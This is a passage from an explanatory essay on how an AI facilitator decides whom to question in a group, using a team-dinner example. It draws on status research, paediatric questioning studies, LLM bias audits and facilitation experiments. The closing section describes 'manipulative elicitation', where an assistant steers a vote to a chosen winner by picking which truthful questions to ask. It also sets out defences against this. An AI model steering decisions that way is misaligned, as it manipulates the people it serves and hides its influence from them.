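Yang and colleagues also warn against copying their fixed hierarchy in real products. They recommend basing authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, because using seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities. At the dinner, under such rules, Ana would control the budget and Dev would control information about his health.

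### When to ask the senior person first

If Ana's decision could make the other questions unnecessary, the assistant has a good reason to start with her. Suppose the bistro is suitable only if she approves the price, it sends invoices, and Dev can climb the stairs. If any answer is no, the assistant books the canteen and stops asking. To disturb people as little as possible, it should start with the question that has the lowest penalty relative to its chance of ending the matter:

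| Question | Penalty for asking | Chance that the answer is no | Penalty divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, about the price | 0.2 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Ben, about invoices | 0.2 | 30% | 0.67 |
| Dev, about stairs | 1 | 30% | 3.33 |

If the assistant starts with Ana and ends with Dev, it has to question Dev only 42% of the time, and the average total penalty is 0.74. In the reverse order, the average total penalty is 1.24. If everyone answers truthfully, the three answers together are worth 1.18, so the questions are worth asking only in the first order.

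The assistant can start by asking Ana "What's the limit per person?", since that is her decision, without asking her opinion of the food. Asking "Is the bistro all right?" might lead her to praise it before anyone else has answered. The assistant should ask about the limit in a direct message, in case she adds her opinion anyway. It can then post the limit in the chat and collect everyone's preferences privately, including hers.

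An early decision can also rule out something that a later answer would have justified. Ana might refuse to pay for taxis because she assumes that everyone can walk to the restaurant, and Dev might then hesitate to say that he can't. The assistant should treat her answer as provisional if it depends on an assumption about other people. If it learns that someone needs a taxi, it can ask her to approve the fare without saying who the taxi is for.

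## Fairness in who gets asked

A question can give someone a say, create work for them, or both, so fairness can require asking one person more questions and another fewer. For example, Chloe may welcome being asked which restaurant she would like, while asking Ben to find an old bill gives him a chore.

| Question | What the respondent gets | A fair way to share it out |
|---|---|---|
| "Which restaurant would you like?" | A say in the result | Ask everyone who is going |
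| "Could you look up the last bill?" | Work | Take turns among the people who can do it |
| "Are stairs all right for you?" | A say, at the price of some privacy | Ask in private and let people decline |

Counting questions doesn't show who is better off. If Ben gets ten a month and Chloe gets none, Ben may be overworked, but Chloe may also be overlooked.

### How groups choose whom to ask

People working together on a problem soon form a ranking. Some members get more chances to contribute, receive more praise for the same contributions, and win more disagreements. In *Status Organizing Processes*, Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980) call the chances to contribute *action opportunities* and give "being asked questions" as one example.

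They explain the ranking with *expectation states theory*. Members form expectations about who will do well, then treat one another accordingly. If the team expects Ana to know about restaurants, people ask her, her answers shape the choice, and she seems even more knowledgeable the next time. Nobody asks Chloe, so nobody sees evidence that she knows more.

Groups of strangers with equal status develop such a ranking gradually. When members differ in age, sex, race or occupation, the ranking appears almost at once, even if the difference has nothing to do with the task. According to Berger and colleagues, people treat a status difference as relevant unless something shows that it isn't.

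Berger and colleagues acknowledge that few careful studies have examined action opportunities. They describe a 1976 experiment by Eskilson and Wiley in which the leaders of three-person groups had information that their followers lacked. Followers asked male leaders for it more often than they asked female leaders. In a 1958 study by Katz, Goldston and Benjamin, both Black and white participants talked more to the white members of their group, although the researchers had matched everyone for intelligence and made them display equal ability.

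These studies are old, and attitudes have changed since. Berger and colleagues also report that status differences matter less among people who already know each other. This helps Ben and Dev but not Chloe, who has just joined.

### Which children doctors question

Stivers and Majid (2007), in *Questioning Children*, measured who was asked questions in real conversations. They analysed 322 visits from video recordings of 38 paediatricians around Los Angeles. The patients were aged two and a half to ten and had symptoms such as a cough or earache. The children hardly ever spoke unprompted, so the doctors' questions were almost their only way to take part.

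The doctors asked 6,609 questions. They directed 60% to a parent and 37% to the child, and left it open who should answer only 3% of the time. A statistical model estimated how various factors changed the odds that a doctor would pick the child:

| Factor | Odds of picking the child multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The question is about the child's own life, the examination or what the child feels | 5.58 |
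| The child is a year older | 1.22 |
| The father is present | 1.63 |
| The parent is Black rather than white | 0.22 |
| Each step up in parental education, for Black compared with white families | 1.56 |
| Each step up in parental education, for Latino compared with white families | 1.32 |

If a white child had a 37% chance of getting a particular question, multiplying the odds by 0.22 would reduce it to 11%. Stivers and Majid present this as a general effect of race, but it varied with education, which had five levels. Each step up multiplied the odds for Black children by 1.56 relative to white children, so the figure of 0.22 describes families at or near the bottom of the scale, and the gap disappears after three or four steps. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.71, because only about 40 of the families were Black.

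Stivers and Majid suggest that the doctors unconsciously judged some children to be less competent. They didn't measure the doctors' attitudes, and they can't rule out that the families' behaviour led the doctors to question the parents. But Black parents were no more likely than white parents to answer for their children, which counts against the idea that Black parents wanted to be questioned instead.

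The doctors asked Black families an average of 21.5 questions per visit and white families 18.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who counted only the questions each family got would have missed the pattern. An assistant's developer could make the same mistake by comparing teams instead of looking at whom the assistant questions within each one.

### Testing an assistant for the same bias

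There seems to be no published test of whether AI facilitators call on people differently because of their names or titles. A developer could run one by giving an assistant the same chat many times, changing only the names and titles. For example, if a participant writes "I've been to the bistro a few times" and the assistant then needs to know whether the place is noisy, it should ask that participant as often when they are labeled "Chloe, trainee" as when they are labeled "Ana, manager".

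*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, offers a useful procedure. It compared models' answers about patients whose race and sex were either stated or implied by a name. Four open-weight models showed no difference on six cases after correction for the number of comparisons. The one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name, so the audit recommends using several names for each group. It also recommends reporting the *noise floor*, which is how much the answers vary when identity stays the same. Turning a model's reasoning on or off could change its answers by more than any difference linked to identity, so developers should test the exact version that people will use.

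This audit found no bias, but that isn't very reassuring about facilitators. A model can recommend a dose for each patient separately, but a facilitator often has to pick one person over the others. If it leans even slightly towards Ana and always picks the person it ranks highest, she gets every question.

The test should include facts unrelated to rank, such as noise, and decisions the manager makes, such as the budget. An assistant that stopped asking Ana about the budget would pass a crude test of equal treatment but be worse at its job. The test also has to be large. If each of four people should get 25% of the questions, detecting a rise to 30% for one of them takes about 1,250 chats in each version, assuming independent results between versions.

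Testing with short chats may not be enough either. The survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) cites evidence that models' social and political biases can worsen during a discussion. Assistants that listen to meetings need a separate test with different voices. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) found that audio models start to discriminate by gender as they learn to recognise it from a speaker's voice.

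### How the assistant stops asking Chloe

An assistant can exclude Chloe without reacting to her name or title at all. Suppose it needs to know whether the bistro will invoice the company, with the same values and the same 70% starting estimate as before, and Ben is on holiday. An informant who is right with probability *r*, whether the true answer is yes or no, is worth

7.6*r* − 4.8

before subtracting the penalty for asking, or nothing if *r* is below about 0.63. Chloe organised dinners at the bistro in her last job and is right 90% of the time, so her answer is worth 2.04. The assistant doesn't know this. It assumes that newcomers are right 60% of the time, which makes her answer worth nothing, so it doesn't ask her. It then has no new evidence about her, and makes the same choice next month.

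Over time, the assistant will tend to discover whom it overrates but not whom it underrates. If it wrongly believes that Ana is right 90% of the time, it will keep asking her, and some of her wrong answers will come to light when a bill arrives. Newcomers and people who write little are likely to suffer most from being underrated, because the assistant has the least evidence about them.

If the assistant always asks Ana, her colleagues may assume she is the one who knows and start asking her too.

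### What fairer asking costs

The simplest remedy is to ask Chloe occasionally, even when her answer seems worthless. Suppose a quarter of newcomers are right 90% of the time, and the rest guess and are right 50% of the time. The average is 60%, so an assistant that uses only the average would never ask any of them. It could instead ask Chloe three yes-or-no questions whose answers it can check, such as whether the bistro opens on Mondays, and rely on her about invoices only if she gets all three right. A well-informed newcomer would pass 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one who guesses.

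If every question carries a penalty of 0.2, the three trial questions lower the assistant's score by 0.6. After that, the assistant gains an average of about 0.22 per dinner, so it makes up the loss by the third dinner if nobody better informed is available. But Chloe might resent a quiz from an assistant that already knows the answers. It would be better to ask her, preferably in private, about things the assistant needs to know and can confirm later.

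A guaranteed share of the questions is easier to explain to a team. Suppose the assistant has 20 factual questions a month and would normally send them all to Ben, whose answers are worth 1.28 each. Reserving two each for Ana, Chloe and Dev loses 30% of the total value if their answers are worth nothing. If Chloe is right 90% of the time, her two answers could be worth 4.08, compared with 2.56 for two of Ben's. But the assistant gains this only if it acts on her answers, and it won't while it estimates that she is right 60% of the time. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) distinguishes *participation equity*, which concerns who gets to speak, from *epistemic equity*, which concerns whose ideas the group takes up, and a guaranteed share provides only the first.

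Some discussion platforms already equalise speaking opportunities. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform and Frankly manage turns automatically so that assertive or high-status people don't get more chances to speak. Pol.is and deliberation.io limit how much each user can contribute. Equal turns make sense when everyone's opinion counts equally, but they are a slow way to get a specific fact, such as a detail about an invoice, from the person who knows it.

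A limit on questions protects people like Ben. The assistant might not need a fixed limit if it properly counted the burden of each question. Suppose the first question someone gets in a month carries a penalty of 0.1, the second 0.2, and so on. If Ana is right 70% of the time, her answers are worth 0.52 before the penalty. Ben is the better choice for the first eight questions, but his ninth would be worth 0.38 after the penalty, compared with 0.42 for Ana's first. A fixed limit is cruder, but it still works when the assistant can't tell how annoyed Ben is.

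The assistant could also give more weight to people with more at stake. This would help Dev in the choice of restaurant, but it would do little to spare him an embarrassing question. In the earlier example, asking him in public left him 0.3 worse off on average, while the other three gained 0.7 each. Even if the assistant counted Dev's utility double, asking would still produce a net gain of 1.5. The assistant would stop asking only if it gave his utility more than seven times the weight of anyone else's. Asking him privately is a much simpler way to protect him. Weighting by stake also gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

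None of these remedies directly changes what the team expects of Chloe. In a 1972 experiment described by Berger and colleagues, Cohen and Roper taught Black schoolchildren to build a radio. This training alone didn't make groups of Black and white children more equal in a later game, but the groups did become more equal when the Black children also taught white children to build the radio, which gave both reason to revise their expectations. Such improvements can last, at least briefly. Pugh and Wahrman trained men and women to believe that the women were better at a task, and the women were still harder to sway the next day with new partners.

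For the dinner, the assistant could write, "Chloe was right about the bistro's invoices." Ana and Ben would then learn of her expertise too. The assistant should credit everyone in the same way, or it might sound surprised that a newcomer knew something.

### A facilitator that tries to hear from everyone

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a facilitator deliberately draws everyone into the discussion. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups of five and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. They spread 30 facts about the cities among the members so that each person's own facts favoured Myloria, although all the facts together favoured Eldoron.

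Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o, instructed to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
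| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups mentioned significantly more facts with GPT-4o than in any other condition. GPT-4o increased the number of new facts from the member who contributed the fewest, but not from the member who contributed the most, so the improvement seems to have come partly from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. It addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

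However, the groups didn't make better decisions. The differences in how often they chose Eldoron could easily be due to chance. Many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but still chose another. Their choices were more closely related to the facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, than to the facts about the other two cities. Getting a quiet person to speak doesn't help much if the group has already settled on an answer.

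Some participants said that GPT-4o's direct requests got quiet members to talk, but one felt pressured and singled out. Participants rated GPT-4o as more distracting than the human facilitators, though the groups it facilitated were about as happy with the task and with each other as the rest.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the GPT-5 facilitator in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues did improve decisions. But that facilitator also raised counterarguments, and the groups in that experiment were smaller, so the better result may not be due to the newer model. Neither experiment gives a reason to expect equal participation alone to improve a decision. A team may still want equal participation because the people affected by a decision should have a chance to influence it.

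Asking people whether they felt included is a poor way to check that they took part equally. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the variance in how many messages each member sent differed little, at 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with one that summarised and 2.14 with one that also asked questions and encouraged people to justify their views. Both kinds of facilitator slightly reduced how much people wrote.

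The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups gave one women's charity 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, even though facilitation didn't significantly change how much they agreed. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them.

Participants were nicknamed after colours in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues and after animals in Parisi's. Because these nicknames were neutral, neither study can show whether a facilitator favours people by sex or race.

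### Steering a vote with truthful answers

An assistant could question everyone and still decide the outcome of a vote by choosing what to ask. In *Manipulative Elicitation*, Dey shows how this can happen when an assistant picks the option with the lowest maximum regret, the rule described earlier for votes with missing preferences.

Suppose all four colleagues can get into the bistro, the canteen and the noodle bar, and the place with the most first choices wins. Ana likes the noodle bar best, and the other three prefer the bistro:

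| Person | True order of preference | What the assistant asks | Truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Noodle bar, bistro, canteen | "Noodle bar or bistro?" and "Noodle bar or canteen?" | Noodle bar, both times |
| Ben | Bistro, noodle bar, canteen | "Noodle bar or canteen?" | Noodle bar |
| Chloe | Bistro, noodle bar, canteen | "Noodle bar or canteen?" | Noodle bar |
| Dev | Bistro, noodle bar, canteen | "Noodle bar or canteen?" | Noodle bar |

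If the assistant knew everyone's preferences, the bistro would win by three votes to one. But from these answers, it knows only that the noodle bar is Ana's first choice and that the canteen is nobody's first choice. If it picks the noodle bar, the worst case is that the other three want the bistro, which would win by two votes. If it picks the bistro or the canteen, the worst case is that all four want the noodle bar, which would win by four votes. The noodle bar has the lowest maximum regret, so the assistant books it.

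The assistant never asked Ben, Chloe or Dev about the place they wanted, even though everyone got at least one question and nobody lied. If it had asked Ben and Chloe "Bistro or noodle bar?", their answers would have been enough to make the bistro win.

Dey proves that this kind of manipulation is possible for a large class of voting rules that give each option a score. Someone who knows everyone's full preferences can choose questions that make any option the sole winner, unless its true score is the lowest possible, such as an option with no first-choice votes under the rule used here. An assistant that remembers a team's past dinners could know enough to do this. It could also produce a similar result by accident if it mostly asked about the restaurant Ana had suggested.

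As a defence, Dey proposes requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of options. Finding a successful manipulation then becomes *NP-complete* for the common voting rules, so no known method is fast in every large case. This doesn't protect a team of four choosing among three restaurants, because a computer can quickly try every possible set of questions.

A high enough minimum can still prevent the manipulation. In this example, a minimum of two people per pair isn't enough, because the assistant could ask only Ana and Ben to compare the bistro with the noodle bar and choose the other questions so that the noodle bar still wins. With a minimum of three, the bistro wins no matter which three people compare each pair.

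The team could also check the questions. If the assistant had asked them in the shared chat, Ben might have noticed that only Ana was asked to compare the bistro with anything else. With private questions, nobody can see this. After the vote, the assistant could publish the questions without the answers, as long as none of the questions are sensitive.
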